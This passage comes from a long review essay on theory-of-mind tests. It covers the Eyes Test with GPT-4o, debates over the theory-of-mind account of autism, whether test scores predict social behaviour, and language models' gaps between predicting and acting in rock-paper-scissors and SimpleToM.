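Akben and colleagues see the voting results as evidence for the wisdom of crowds. But the developers of the original test kept only items on which most people chose the target answer, so a large enough group of people should match the answer key almost perfectly, whether or not the key is right about the faces. On the multiracial version, where the correct answer is the expression the person in the photograph was posing, groups of people had a much smaller advantage over groups of GPT-4o runs.

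In *GPT-4o reads the mind in the eyes*, Strachan, Pansardi and colleagues (2024) showed the test's photographs both upright and upside down. They tested GPT-4o in August and September 2024, along with 51 people on the original test and 400 on the multiracial one. GPT-4o did better than people on upright faces and worse on inverted ones. On the original test, inversion halved people's odds of a right answer and cut GPT-4o's to about a twelfth of their upright level. On the multiracial version, GPT-4o scored below chance on inverted faces.

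GPT-4o also made the same mistakes repeatedly. With inverted faces, it systematically confused "threatening" with "scared", the mistake that people were least likely to make. Consistent errors don't cancel out, which helps explain why voting improved GPT-4o's scores so little.

The inversion result shows that GPT-4o's skill depends on seeing faces the usual way up, but it is weak evidence about emotions in particular, because GPT models are known to have trouble with rotated images. A useful control would ask something simpler about the same upside-down photographs, such as which way the eyes are looking. If GPT-4o also got that wrong, its problem would be processing the inverted image rather than inferring the mental state.

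Strachan and colleagues also found that GPT-4o was more accurate on White faces than on non-White ones, while people did about equally well on both. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a company's summary of a different study, reports instead that GPT-4o did worst on White faces, scoring 83.3 percent, compared with 94.4 percent on Black faces and 86.1 percent on Korean faces. The summary contains obvious errors, including an impossibly low human average, so it is weak evidence.

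GPT-4o is now an old model, and there don't seem to be published Eyes Test scores for the leading models of 2026. They would probably do at least as well as GPT-4o on upright faces.

### Other explanations for a high score

Models may well have seen the Eyes Test's photographs and answers in their training data, since the test has been in print since 2001 and thousands of papers cite it. Strachan and colleagues used the multiracial version partly for this reason. That version first appeared online in April 2024, after GPT-4o's training data ended in October 2023. Akben and colleagues found that GPT-4o's accuracy was 7 points lower on the multiracial version than on the original, while people's was 9 points lower. If GPT-4o had relied on memorised answers to the original, its accuracy should have fallen more than people's.

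That safeguard no longer works for newer models, which may have trained on both versions. Testers now need new, private photographs. They can also check whether a model recognises a test, as Refoua, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025) did in *The next frontier in mindreading?* with a film-based test available only under licence. They asked Gemini 1.5 Pro to name the test, list its questions and give the answers, and it couldn't. This check is useful, but a model that can't recite the test might still choose a familiar answer when it sees the options.

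A model might also find the right answer from the words alone. To test this, an evaluator can show it the four options without the photograph and ask it to pick the likeliest answer. Guessing would give about 9 out of 36 on average, and 15 or more only about 2 percent of the time. A model that scored well above chance would be using either memory or some pattern in the words. Repeating the test with newly written items would help distinguish the two.

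A model can also use the photograph to rule out words, as people do. To check for this, testers could ask it to describe the person's state of mind before they show it the options. They should compare its description with those people write freely, which rarely match the official key. They could also add "none of these" as an option and include some items in which all four words fit poorly. A model that still chose "distrustful" for a face that most people find friendly would be picking the least bad word.

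The best control for vocabulary is to rewrite the answer options in plain language and give the new version to both people and models. If people's scores rise and the models' scores don't, hard words caused some of the original gap.

Agreement with people may also reflect shared but inaccurate impressions of faces. In *Like humans, language models demonstrate face-to-character biases*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked the expected face as the more competent-looking one 89 percent of the time, and GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash did so even more often. People share these impressions, but a face is poor evidence of competence. A model could match a popular answer about a stranger's mood in the same way. A better test would use photographs of people whose feelings are known from other evidence, instead of relying on answers decided by vote or on posed expressions, which show only what someone was trying to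 look like.

Finally, the model may recognise expressions without reasoning about minds. Researchers could test for this by putting the same photograph into different stories. Suppose a woman looks worried as her brother opens a box. In one story, she knows the box is empty and he doesn't. In the other, she thinks it contains his present, but he knows it is empty. To say what she expects him to find, the model has to keep track of her beliefs, which the photograph doesn't show.

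### What the score supports

GPT-4o's results are good evidence that it can choose, from four words, the one most people would choose for an upright photograph of someone's eyes. Memorised answers can't fully explain these results, because it also did well on photographs published after its training data ended. This ability could be useful in an app that describes pictures to blind people, though developers would first need to check the possible difference in performance between White and non-White faces.

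GPT-4o's score doesn't show how often it is right about what people actually feel, and it is very weak evidence of the kind of theory of mind that the Sally-Anne task is meant to test. A low score would be just as hard to interpret, since a model might reason well about beliefs and still see photographs poorly. Anyone who wants to use the Eyes Test as evidence of theory of mind would first have to show that the model can use what it sees in a face to explain or predict what the person does.

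## Group differences and who decides the right answer

Part of the case for the Eyes Test is that autistic people score lower on it than non-autistic people. The Sally-Anne task owes its authority to the same kind of evidence. In the 1985 study, as LaCroix recounts, 85 percent of 27 typically developing children and 86 percent of 14 children with Down's syndrome passed the belief question, but 80 percent of 20 autistic children failed it. All the children answered the control questions correctly. The success of the children with Down's syndrome suggested that a general learning disability couldn't explain the autistic children's failure.

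Once psychologists accepted that autistic people have trouble with theory of mind, they could use this belief to validate new tests:

1. Autistic people have a deficit in theory of mind.
2. Autistic people score lower than non-autistic people on the new test.
3. So the new test measures theory of mind.

The argument is circular if the evidence for the first premise comes from the new test itself, and reviewers have criticized the Eyes Test for this. If the evidence comes from older tests, those tests need support of their own. Gernsbacher and Yergeau report that over 75 percent of the top 500 Google Scholar articles for "theory of mind" and "autism" assert the premise, that autistic people have a theory of mind deficit, without providing original data. Durham University says the idea also spread to textbooks and court rulings.

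A diagnosis of autism partly avoids this circularity, because clinicians base it on behaviour, such as difficulty with back-and-forth conversation, rather than on false-belief tasks. But the same behaviour can have different causes. Someone may find conversation hard because she can't tell what others are thinking, or because she needs longer to process what they say.

Some circularity is also normal in a young science. At first, people could check thermometers only against their own sense of hot and cold, and they later used thermometers to find where that sense was wrong. But different thermometers roughly agreed with one another, whereas different theory of mind tests for adults barely do.

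### Who else fails, and who passes

Gernsbacher and Yergeau dispute the first premise, starting with the claim that the deficit is specific to autism. Children with specific language impairment, Williams syndrome, cerebral palsy or epilepsy also tend to fail false-belief tasks, as do blind and deaf children. Some children with Down's syndrome, the comparison group in 1985, fail them too. Among typically developing children, those with fewer siblings or from poorer families are more likely to fail. Baron-Cohen has since acknowledged that a lack of theory of mind "may not be specific" to autism.

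Adults show a similar pattern. On tasks that use comic strips or other still pictures, people with schizophrenia score on average 0.96 standard deviations below comparison groups, autistic people 0.51 below, and people with depression 0.43 below.

These results mean that a low score can't identify autism. They are weaker evidence against the tests as measures of theory of mind, because several conditions might impair that ability. The strongest evidence against the tests comes from the children with specific language impairment. LaCroix points out that these children have no social or emotional disability, so their failures probably reflect the language of the task.

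Four of the 20 autistic children in the 1985 study passed, which was early evidence against the claim that all autistic people have the deficit. In later studies that LaCroix cites, between 10 and 85 percent of autistic participants failed. The failure rate depends on which autistic people researchers recruit and which task they use, so researchers cannot reliably validate a new test by checking whether autistic people fail it.

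### The picture stories that did not replicate

Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith followed the Sally-Anne study in 1986 with a task that required little language. Children arranged four scrambled pictures into a story. In a "mechanical" story, a boy kicks a rock down a hill. In a "behavioural" one, a girl takes a boy's ice cream. In an "intentional" one, a girl puts down her teddy bear to smell a flower, a boy takes the bear behind her back, and she turns round with her mouth open.

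The autistic children were nearly perfect on the mechanical stories and did as well as typically developing children on the behavioural ones, but did poorly on the intentional ones. On those, they scored an average of 1.714 standard deviations lower than typically developing children (*d* = −1.714). If scores follow a bell curve, only about 4 percent of autistic children would score higher than the average typically developing child.

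Gernsbacher and Yergeau found four published attempts to repeat the experiment, none of which found a significant difference on the intentional stories. The pooled gap was *d* = −0.039, which means that 48 percent of autistic children would score above the average for typically developing children. They also noticed that in the original data, the typically developing children were nearly perfect on the intentional stories but got fewer than half of the mechanical ones right, although the original researchers had called those the simplest. How the stories were sorted is also debatable, since a child who understands why the boy holds his ice cream out of the girl's reach seems to be thinking about what she wants.

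Gernsbacher and Yergeau go too far when they treat a confidence interval that includes zero as near-certainty that there is no effect. Their 99.9 percent interval for the pooled gap runs from −0.690 to 0.611, so the data can't exclude zero, but they can't exclude a gap of two thirds of a standard deviation either. The usual 95 percent interval, calculated from the same figures, runs from about −0.43 to 0.35. The four replications therefore refute the size of the original finding but don't rule out a moderate difference.

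Their choice of interval matters even more for the Strange Stories. The gap in the replications was 0.23, with a 95 percent interval of about 0.08 to 0.38. That interval excludes zero, so by the standard most psychologists use, the replications found a difference, though a much smaller one than the original studies did.

Small samples probably explain much of the shrinkage. The picture study had 21 autistic children. With two groups of 20, a gap has to reach about 0.64 standard deviations to count as statistically significant. If the true gap is 0.5, every significant result from a study of that size exaggerates the gap, and journals have tended to prefer significant results.

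Beals replies in *Is there really no Theory of Mind deficit in autism?* that the four replications still contain signs of a deficit. One of them, by Ozonoff and colleagues, found that autistic participants were significantly worse at perceiving emotions. This is a good reason not to read the four studies as evidence of no differences at all. But it doesn't support the result that failed to replicate, and perceiving an emotion may not require theory of mind in the sense that the picture stories were meant to test.

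### LaCroix and his critics

In 2026, the journal *Psychological Inquiry* published LaCroix's paper with eight commentaries and his response to them. In addition to his charge of moved goalposts, LaCroix argues in a 2023 draft that a cognitive explanation of autism has to fit the order in which things develop. Parents and clinicians can notice differences in gaze and social response at 18 to 24 months, but typically developing children don't pass false-belief tasks until about four, so a failure to develop that ability can't cause the earlier differences. Some researchers answered by widening theory of mind to include early skills such as following another person's gaze. LaCroix objects that the early signs of autism then count as a theory of mind deficit by definition, so the deficit can't explain them.

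He also presents a dilemma. If the tests are good measures of theory of mind, the autistic people who pass them have it, and the claim that autistic people lack it is false. If the tests are bad measures, researchers can't use them to show that anyone lacks it.

The dilemma works against that strong claim but is less effective against the weak claim of frequent difficulty. The weak claim predicts that many autistic people will pass a good test, even though their group average will be lower. LaCroix's argument therefore depends on the tests being bad, especially in the published version of his paper, which concentrates on the weak claim.

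In their reply, *Do autistic people have degrees of disability in ‘theory of mind’?*, Baron-Cohen and 15 colleagues argue that autistic people have, on average, "degrees of disability" in theory of mind. They base this on meta-analyses covering more than 40 years of research.

The pooled results do support an average difference. The gap on still-picture tasks is 0.51 standard deviations, which is medium by psychologists' convention (about 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large). Mount Sinai's *Meta-Analysis Highlights Important Challenges In Cognitive Processing For Adults With Autism* reports medium to large differences in theory of mind for autistic adults without intellectual disability. Wilson's *Do animated triangles reveal a marked difficulty among autistic people* pooled 33 papers with data on more than 3,000 people and found a medium difference on the clips that call for mental-state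 descriptions.

These gaps are far smaller than those of the 1980s and 1990s, but chance does not explain them well. They still may not be gaps in theory of mind, because pooling many studies makes an average more precise without correcting an error that the studies share.

There are signs of such an error here. Wilson also found a small group difference on the control clips, which don't require reasoning about minds. The adults in the Mount Sinai analysis also had medium to large difficulties with processing speed and with verbal learning and memory, any of which could lower a score on a story task. On still-picture tasks, autistic people did significantly worse on questions about intentions but not on questions about false beliefs, the kind that started the debate. Brain-scanning studies offer similar evidence. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Specific Brain Activity During Theory of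 Mind Tasks in Autistic Individuals*, suggest that group differences in brain activity may come from a different way of processing information rather than a core difference in theory of mind. Activity in a brain region is weak evidence about which ability someone is using, but the suggestion fits Wilson's result on the control clips.

The two sides are partly addressing different questions. Baron-Cohen and colleagues have good evidence that the groups differ on the tests, while LaCroix disputes what the tests measure.

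Malinowska, Petrolini and Serpico (2026), in *Why Does the Theory-of-Mind Paradigm of Autism Persist?*, largely agree with LaCroix and ask why contrary evidence hasn't ended the research. They point to underdetermination (the same results fit several theories), the structure of research networks, and the benefits of standard methods. Those benefits also help explain why the tests appeal to AI researchers, who can reuse a familiar task and its forty years of human scores.

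Long, Catmur and Bird (2025) take a middle position. According to *The theory of mind hypothesis of autism*, a summary from the autism research centre CRAE, they think the claim that autistic people lack theory of mind is oversimplified and contrary to the evidence. But they want better theories and tests of theory of mind in autism, whereas LaCroix thinks the research programme has failed.

### How much an average difference can show

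Suppose autistic people score on average 0.5 standard deviations lower than non-autistic people on a test. About 31 percent of them would still score above the average non-autistic person. A clinician who guessed each person's group using a cutoff halfway between the two averages would be right about 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for a coin toss. A gap of this size can be real and interesting to researchers but of little use for judging any one person.

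A difference between autistic and non-autistic groups also tells us little about what the test measures. The groups often differ in several ways, and a test that measured any of them would separate the groups. For the gap to support a test of theory of mind, it should shrink or disappear on equally difficult control items that don't involve minds, and it should remain when the groups have equal language skills. The triangles only partly meet the first condition.

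Finding no gap between the groups would be hard to interpret too. Researchers could conclude either that the test is flawed or that autistic people don't have the deficit, depending on whether they were more convinced of the deficit or of the test. LaCroix complains that researchers have made such choices unevenly. He quotes Bloom and German, who allow that three-year-olds may fail false-belief tasks because the tasks are hard in other ways, yet take some autistic people's failures as a sign that they can't acquire a theory of mind. Bloom and German had a reason, since autistic children in several studies passed the photograph task that three-year-olds fail. But researchers could easily make the same uneven choice with machines, by blaming the test's wording when a model they favour fails and blaming the model when they distrust it.

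### Misunderstanding in both directions

In 2012, the sociologist Damian Milton, who is autistic, proposed a different explanation for autistic people's social difficulties, which he called the double empathy problem. He argued that when autistic and non-autistic people misunderstand each other, both contribute to the failure, because they experience the world differently and have little insight into each other. Gernsbacher and Yergeau quote the literary scholar Sonya Freeman Loftis, who makes the same point by asking why, if autistic people have the deficit, neurotypical people find it so hard to work out what autistic people intend.

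Ordinary theory of mind tests can't show whether an autistic person's low score reflects a deficit or a mismatch between autistic and non-autistic people. Their stories and answer keys mostly come from non-autistic researchers, so an autistic person who takes one is usually being tested on reading non-autistic people. In an empathic accuracy study, people report what they were thinking at certain moments, and others try to infer it. If autistic and non-autistic people both take both roles, the deficit and mismatch explanations predict different results. The percentages below are invented to illustrate the difference.

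| Cause of the difficulty | Non-autistic readers, non-autistic person | Autistic readers, non-autistic person | Non-autistic readers, autistic person | Autistic readers, autistic person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deficit in autistic people | 60% right | 45% right | 60% right | 45% right |
| Mismatch between the groups | 60% right | 45% right | 45% right | 60% right |

A standard test covers only the first two columns, which are the same in both rows. *Inferring Thoughts by and of Individuals With and Without Autism* (June 2026) uses the empathic accuracy method to test the double empathy theory, and covers inferences made by and about people in each group. Results from such a design could also fall between the rows, since a mismatch and a deficit can exist together, or fit neither row, if both groups find autistic people harder to read.

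Some evidence favours Milton. Gernsbacher and Yergeau cite a study in which researchers covertly filmed a conversation and later asked autistic adults what their partner had been thinking and feeling. The autistic adults inferred this as well as the control adults did. The encyclopedia article *Double empathy problem* describes a 2024 review of 52 papers, which found that most autistic people have generally positive experiences with other autistic people. A mismatch theory predicts this, but people can get on well without reading each other's minds accurately. Autistic people may be more patient with each other, or share more interests.

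Other evidence is hard to explain with this theory alone. A mismatch between two kinds of people doesn't account for the differences in processing speed and verbal memory, or for the lower scores on triangles that aren't meant to have minds. It's also not obvious how the theory would apply to Sally, a doll about which the test-taker only needs to know that it left the room. Peking University researchers and their collaborators offer another account, based on what they describe as the largest meta-analysis of social functioning in autism to date. *PKU Research Reveals Hierarchical Structure of Social Functioning Differences in Autism* (2026) reports that the differences follow a hierarchical developmental pattern and aren't scattered across separate abilities.

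The hypothesis is still debated. *In defense of the double empathy problem hypothesis* (2025) calls it an urgently needed alternative to "fallacies and injustices" in mainstream autism research. A mismatch could explain part of the group difference on tests with realistic social scenes but little of the difference on simple false-belief tasks, so the two kinds of test need separate study.

### What makes an answer right

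If autistic and non-autistic people can interpret the same scene differently, it matters who decides which answer is right. The right answers in theory of mind tests come from quite different sources.

| Question | What makes an answer right |
|---|---|
| Where does Sally think the marble is? | What the story says she has seen and heard |
| What was this person thinking at that moment? | The person's own report |
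| Why did the girl say she loved the present? | A scoring guide based on what the writer meant |
| Was the remark rude? Which word fits these eyes? | What most people say, or what the researchers expect them to say |

Anyone can check the first kind of answer against the story, so someone who disagrees has to point to a fact that the answer key doesn't account for. With the last kind, a person can disagree with the key without getting any facts wrong. For example, whether it is rude to call your host's curtains horrible depends partly on how your friends talk to one another.

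Majority answers can be useful evidence of what is right. In *Verifiable Social Reasoning for LLM Assistants*, a majority vote of ten people was right in 88 percent of the situations. But if a benchmark used such votes as its answer key, a model that was always right would score only 88 percent, while a model that gave the majority's answer every time, including its mistakes, would score 100 percent.

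The triangle animations have a similar problem, although researchers designed them to show particular interactions. An article listed in The Transmitter's *Theory of mind* reports that people's interpretations of "social" animations don't always match the researchers' labels. A viewer may reasonably see two triangles playing where the answer key lists one tricking the other.

LaCroix argues that even the Sally-Anne task has no determinate answer. A child may believe that adults simply know things, in which case Sally knows where the marble is. A child may also think that Anne is always up to mischief and that Sally will guess what she has done. This second reading is plausible because Frith, Leslie and Baron-Cohen have all written of "naughty Anne", and in several videos of the task the experimenter uses that phrase or "tricky Anne". LaCroix found no script of what the children heard in the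 1985 study.

These are good reasons to ask a child why she chose the box, but weaker reasons to think that the question has no right answer. A tester can remove the doubt by saying that Anne has never touched the marble before and that Sally has no idea anything has happened, and then asking where Sally *thinks* the marble is. If a child still says the box, neither of LaCroix's explanations fits. His explanations also have to account for why most of the children with Down's syndrome, who heard the same story, chose the basket.

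### "Like a six-year-old"

Kosinski reported that GPT-4 matched the performance of six-year-olds on false-belief tasks. Even if the scores were fully comparable, this description would suggest that GPT-4 performs like a six-year-old on other tasks too, which the scores don't establish. Psychologists can describe a child by an age because children's abilities develop in a rough order, so a child who does as well as an average six-year-old on one task will probably do about as well on the next.

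GPT-4's abilities didn't come in that order, since it also outscored adults on questions about the most deeply nested beliefs in the study by Street and colleagues, which no ordinary six-year-old does. An "age" for GPT-4 therefore describes its score on one test and gives no reason to expect a six-year-old's other social abilities. For newer models, an age label is mostly uninformative, since some of them answer every Sally-Anne question correctly, as most older children and adults do.

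Comparisons with clinical groups are even less reliable. *Does ChatGPT have a typical or atypical theory of mind?* (Attanasio et al., 2024) compared ChatGPT-3.5 and ChatGPT-4 with autistic and typically developing people on an advanced story test and a task about emotions. On the emotion task, ChatGPT-3.5 did worse than the typically developing group and did not differ significantly from the autistic group. The paper also likened both models' wordy, repetitive answers to the conversational style of some autistic people.

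Finding no significant difference between two groups doesn't show that they are alike, especially in a small study. Two test-takers can also get the same score while missing different questions for different reasons. The similarity in style is even less informative, since a user can make a chatbot less wordy by asking for one sentence. And there is no standard autistic score to compare a model with. If autistic participants' failure rates on false-belief tasks range from 10 to 85 percent, a model that fails half the time would match the autistic participants in some studies and do much better or worse than those in others.

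Such comparisons can also do harm. LaCroix (2026) argues in *Les autistes et les machines*, a June talk in French, that claims about machine theory of mind make AI seem more human and autistic people less so. If theory of mind is part of what makes us human, and a chatbot has it while autistic people lack it, then the chatbot is in that respect more human than they are, which is both false and insulting. Kosinski, like Street and colleagues, repeats the old premise about autism, explaining the importance of theory of mind partly by naming autism among the conditions in which it is impaired.

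### Does a high score reflect only a style?

In the same talk, LaCroix argues that the benchmarks measure conformity to a particular linguistic style of social reasoning rather than understanding itself. He thinks a model does well because it has absorbed the ways of answering that are common in its training text, and he draws a lesson about the tests from this.

GPT-4's trouble with the faux pas test supports LaCroix, since the model lost marks for calling the stories unclear even though it could tell which answer was more likely. Autistic commentators cited in his earlier draft answer the Sally-Anne question in a very similar way, suggesting that Sally will very probably look in the basket but might look in the box, look somewhere else, or not look at all. Both answers are reasonable, but a scoring key that accepts only a firm commitment penalises them for their style. The Eyes Test, whose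 correct answers are decided by majority, also fits LaCroix's description.

His claim is harder to defend for Kosinski's tasks, because their controls require different answers to stories with almost the same wording. A habit of talking about feelings wouldn't produce those different answers. GPT-4 may have passed most of the tasks by following some narrow rule, but that rule had to depend on what John had seen and heard, which is a fact about the story whatever one's style of reasoning. People also don't need a non-autistic way of thinking to get such questions right, since only 10 percent of autistic participants failed in one of the studies that LaCroix cites.

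LaCroix could reply that a model that tracks what John saw has still only learned patterns from text. That may be true, but it concerns how the model reaches its answers, and it would apply equally to a test with a perfect answer key. The claim about style is narrower and easier to check. If it is right, a model's advantage should be larger on questions where the majority decides the answer than on questions where the facts of the story decide it.

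Benchmark designers could test that prediction by scoring the two kinds of question separately. They could also ask autistic and non-autistic people to write stories and answer keys, then have models answer questions about all the stories. If a model did equally well on both groups' factual questions but agreed mainly with the non-autistic keys about what was rude, LaCroix would be right about questions of rudeness but wrong about factual ones.

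Even questions that look factual need checking. In the story about Lucy and the glass-fronted cabinet, the answer scored as correct was not the one most people gave, and the story did not establish it. A designer who finds such a disagreement should first ask people to explain their answers. If the explanations rest on different assumptions about what Lucy could see and when, the story needs another sentence to specify this.

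## Whether scores predict social behaviour

A test may predict people's behaviour poorly even if everyone accepts its answer key. Someone could explain every character in the Strange Stories and still talk over her friends at dinner. Baron-Cohen has described theory of mind as "the basic machinery for social engagement". Gernsbacher and Yergeau argue that if the tests measure that machinery, scores should predict how people function socially and emotionally, and that in many studies they don't.

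### What the scores predict in people

Gernsbacher and Yergeau list dozens of samples in which scores did not significantly predict some part of social or emotional life. These are the largest for each outcome:

| Outcome | Largest samples with no significant link |
|---|---|
| Autistic traits | 1,513 non-autistic adults; 638 non-autistic children |
| Empathy and emotional understanding | 484 non-autistic adults; 395 autistic adults |
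| Everyday social skills | 398 non-autistic children; 164 non-autistic adults |
| Peer relations and helpful behaviour | 263 non-autistic children; 128 non-autistic children |
| Social attention, cooperation, persuasion, deception and avoidance | 402 non-autistic adolescents; 77 autistic children |

A study of 1,513 people would almost certainly detect a correlation of .10, so the first null result is informative. Many of the other null results are less informative. Several samples on peer relations had 115 children, and a study of that size would miss a true correlation of .19 nearly half the time. The last row is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the study of 402 adolescents concerned attachment (how anxious people are about close relationships and how much they avoid them), which has little to do with persuasion or deception.

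The sample of 395 autistic adults comes from Baron-Cohen's own research group. The researchers used machine learning to sort the participants into higher and lower scorers on a theory of mind task, then compared the two groups. They found that the groups differed in language skill, but not in age, sex, anxiety, depression, empathy, autistic traits or the severity of autism symptoms.

Pooled results for children are more favourable. *Meta-Analysis of Theory of Mind and Peer Popularity* (2015) combined 20 studies of 2,096 children and found a correlation of .19 between theory of mind and popularity. The link was stronger for girls (.30) than for boys (.12). Imuta, Henry and colleagues, in *Theory of mind and prosocial behavior in childhood*, pooled 76 studies of 6,432 children and found the same correlation, .19, between theory of mind and helpful behaviour.

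A correlation of .19 is real but small. If theory of mind scores and popularity both follow bell curves, about 56 percent of children with above-average scores would be more popular than average, compared with 44 percent of children with below-average scores. Studies of a link this weak could easily produce many of the null results in Gernsbacher and Yergeau's list, so the two sets of findings are compatible.

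The link may not be specific to theory of mind either. *Does Preschool Executive Function Predict Social, Health and Behavioral Outcomes?* pooled 115 studies and found that executive function correlates at .10 to .28 with social outcomes such as peer acceptance and helpfulness. But executive function probably doesn't explain the whole link. If it correlates at .20 with popularity and at .22 with theory of mind scores (the adjusted figure Westra cites), controlling for it would lower the correlation between theory of mind and popularity only from .19 to about .15. Popularity might also improve theory of mind, since popular children have more friends to learn from.

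The evidence for autistic adults is mixed. Wong, Boulton and colleagues (2025) tested 305 people and reported the finding in their title, *Executive Function and Social Cognition Performance Predicts Social Difficulty for Autistic Adults*. *Individual and Relational Social Impairments in Adults With Autism Spectrum Disorder* looked at how autistic and non-autistic adults got on when they met. The autistic adults did worse on measures of social cognition, but their non-autistic partners' abilities were the best predictors of how the meetings went. Non-autistic people with better social cognition rated the conversations more highly, yet their autistic partners found them more awkward. How a conversation goes therefore depends on both people, and a test of only one of them can't capture it.

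### Weak outcomes and selective lists

Beals objects to the choice of outcomes. In the third part of *Is there really no Theory of Mind deficit in autism?*, she points out that autistic traits include repetitive behaviour and low social motivation, which have no obvious connection with working out where Sally will look in a false-belief test. A good test could therefore fail to predict those traits. She also doubts that we can learn much about autism from studies of non-autistic people. This is a fair criticism of claims about autism, but those studies are still evidence on whether the tests predict behaviour in general.

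Beals's more serious charge is that some of the cited studies found the opposite. Gernsbacher and Yergeau count a study of 638 children by Ronald and colleagues among the failures to predict autistic traits. Beals says it found a significant link to those traits, particularly communication difficulties. She says the same of a study of 100 autistic adolescents by Jones and colleagues, in which theory of mind was associated with both social communication and repetitive behaviour. A study that compares several tests with several outcomes can produce both significant and non-significant results, so either side can cite it. The best protection against such selective citation is to pool all the results, which nobody in this exchange did for autistic traits.

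Poor measurement of the outcomes could also hide a link. Many studies rely on self-reports, and Gernsbacher and Yergeau themselves note that most people misjudge their own theory of mind. Eight in ten American college students rate theirs as better than average. If people judge themselves this poorly, a mismatch between their test scores and their self-ratings is weak evidence against the test.

The popularity studies mostly avoid this problem because, according to the University of Queensland, classmates and teachers provided the ratings, but those ratings still contain noise. If the theory of mind tests had a reliability of .68 and the ratings one of .50, a correlation of .19 would correspond to about .33 with perfect measurement (.19 / √(.68 × .50)). That would leave almost nine tenths of the variation in popularity unexplained. The scores may help a researcher compare large groups of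 children, but they are of little use for predicting how one child will get on at school.

### Predicting a partner and adapting to one

Researchers can observe a language model's behaviour directly, hundreds of times if necessary, instead of relying on questionnaires. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that researchers need to do this. They distinguish *literal* theory of mind, which is predicting what someone else will do, from *functional* theory of mind, which is adapting one's own behaviour to that person. They think we can't assume that a model will act on its predictions, as we usually do with people.

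Their main example is rock, paper, scissors. A model plays 100 rounds against an opponent that always makes the same move, scoring 1 point for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss. If the opponent always plays rock, a sensible player would try a few moves and then play paper every time. The researchers gave each model the record of earlier rounds and asked it to choose a move. In a separate prompt, they asked it to predict the opponent's move.

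They measured functional theory of mind by *regret*, the points that the best possible strategy would have earned minus the points the model did earn. They also calculated how well the model would have done if it had always made the best reply to its own predictions. For comparison, they ran a simple learning program that keeps a table of which moves have paid off. Converted from regret into points, the results for some older models are:

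| Player | Correct predictions | Points earned out of 100 | Points if it had acted on its predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 70B (2023) | 96.8% | 3 | 95 |
| LLaMA-2 70B Chat (2023) | 92.1% | 14 | 88 |
| Mixtral 8x7B (2023) | 96.7% | 46 | 95 |
| Table-keeping program | 97.4% | 92 | 96 |

In rock, paper, scissors, LLaMA-2 70B correctly predicted its opponent's next move almost every time but played little better than chance. In early trials, the models had chosen the three moves about equally often. That is the standard strategy against an opponent who might exploit any pattern, but it is a poor one against an opponent who has played rock fifty times in a row.

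Riemer and colleagues then told a newer model, LLaMA-3 70B, what its opponent was about to play. The model earned only about 76 points, or 85 when the prompt also stressed maximising its reward. Removing the payoff table from the second prompt raised the total to 90. The researchers think the model had trouble reasoning over the long record of the game.

This follow-up is good evidence of a gap between knowing and doing, but it weakens the case for calling the gap a failure of theory of mind. A player who has been told the opponent's next move doesn't need to work out anything else about the opponent and only has to choose the reply that wins. A model that can't do that reliably would have the same trouble against an opponent that had no mind.

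A model can also score higher than it would by acting on its own predictions. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning earned about 93 points against the unchanging opponents, although it predicted their moves correctly only 64 percent of the time. Acting on its stated predictions would have earned it about 46 points, so it wasn't using the predictions it gave when asked to choose its moves. Against opponents that reacted to its moves, it earned only about 9 points.

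*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the mismatch a "knowing-doing gap". *EnactToM* (2026) is a newer benchmark of functional theory of mind for embodied agents. Riemer and colleagues tested open models that are now old, so their results show that a model can predict another agent's behaviour without adapting to it, but not whether this happens in the leading models of 2026.

### The mouldy crisps

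The gap also appears in stories. In *SimpleToM*, Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) had language models generate 3,600 two-sentence stories and kept the 1,147 that all three human annotators judged sound. In one, a can of Pringles contains mouldy crisps. Mary picks up the can in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The model being tested answers three questions: whether Mary is likely to be aware of the mould, whether she will pay for the crisps or report the mould, and, given that she paid, whether that was reasonable.

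The answers should be easy to connect, because Mary doesn't know about the mould, so she will pay, and nobody could blame her. Guessing would score 50 percent on each question. A later version of the paper includes GPT-5.

| Model | Is she aware? | What will she do? | Was it reasonable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
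| o1-preview (2024) | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |

Reminding a model of its own answer about awareness raised its scores considerably. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score rose to 96.9 percent on the second question and 84.1 percent on the third, and GPT-4o's rose to 82.8 and 42.2 percent. Asking the models to think step by step helped less. In one story, a neighbour sees Emily carrying a toolbox that has a venomous snake hidden in it. GPT-4o reasoned at length about the danger and concluded that the neighbour would call animal control, without considering how the neighbour could know about the snake.

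These results fit Wagner and colleagues' point that people must first decide whether to think about someone's mental state at all. The model doesn't have to make that decision when it is asked about awareness, because the question already refers to a mental state. The question about paying lacks that cue, and the reminder supplies it.

SimpleToM has a weakness too, though, because the character is unaware in every story. The right answers are always that she isn't aware, that she will act as if nothing is wrong, and that this was reasonable. A model that always attributes ignorance would get full marks on the first question without understanding anything, much as LLaMA2-70B probably did on the faux pas test. One that tends to find fault would score far below 50 percent on the third. The constant answers may also explain why Soubki and Rambow's small models scored 97 to 100 percent after a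 little training. Matched stories in which Mary has looked inside the can would show how much of the gap comes from such tendencies.

The third question is ambiguous too. "Was that reasonable?" can mean "Was it sensible given what she knew?" or "Was it a good idea to buy mouldy crisps?" A model that interprets it the second way will answer no regardless of what it understands about Mary.

GPT-5 seems to be the newest large commercial model with published SimpleToM scores. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, from October 2026, tests only small open models. In it, Llama-3.1-8B scored 99.4 percent on awareness and 28.9 percent on behaviour, a gap of about 70 points. Gu and colleagues had found 88.1 and 38.5 percent for the same model, a gap of about 50 points. The model scored 26.2 percent on judgment in the newer study and 54.6 percent in the older one. The size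 of the gap evidently depends on how researchers run the test.

The gap also depends on the benchmark. On OpenToM, which has longer stories, the three small models scored at most 8.5 points higher on questions about mental states than on questions that required using them. On another benchmark, one model did better on the second kind. Helping a model with one skill can also hurt another. Worked examples raised Llama's behaviour score from 28.9 to 66.0 percent but lowered its judgment score from 26.2 to 14.0 percent.

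### Games against a thinking opponent

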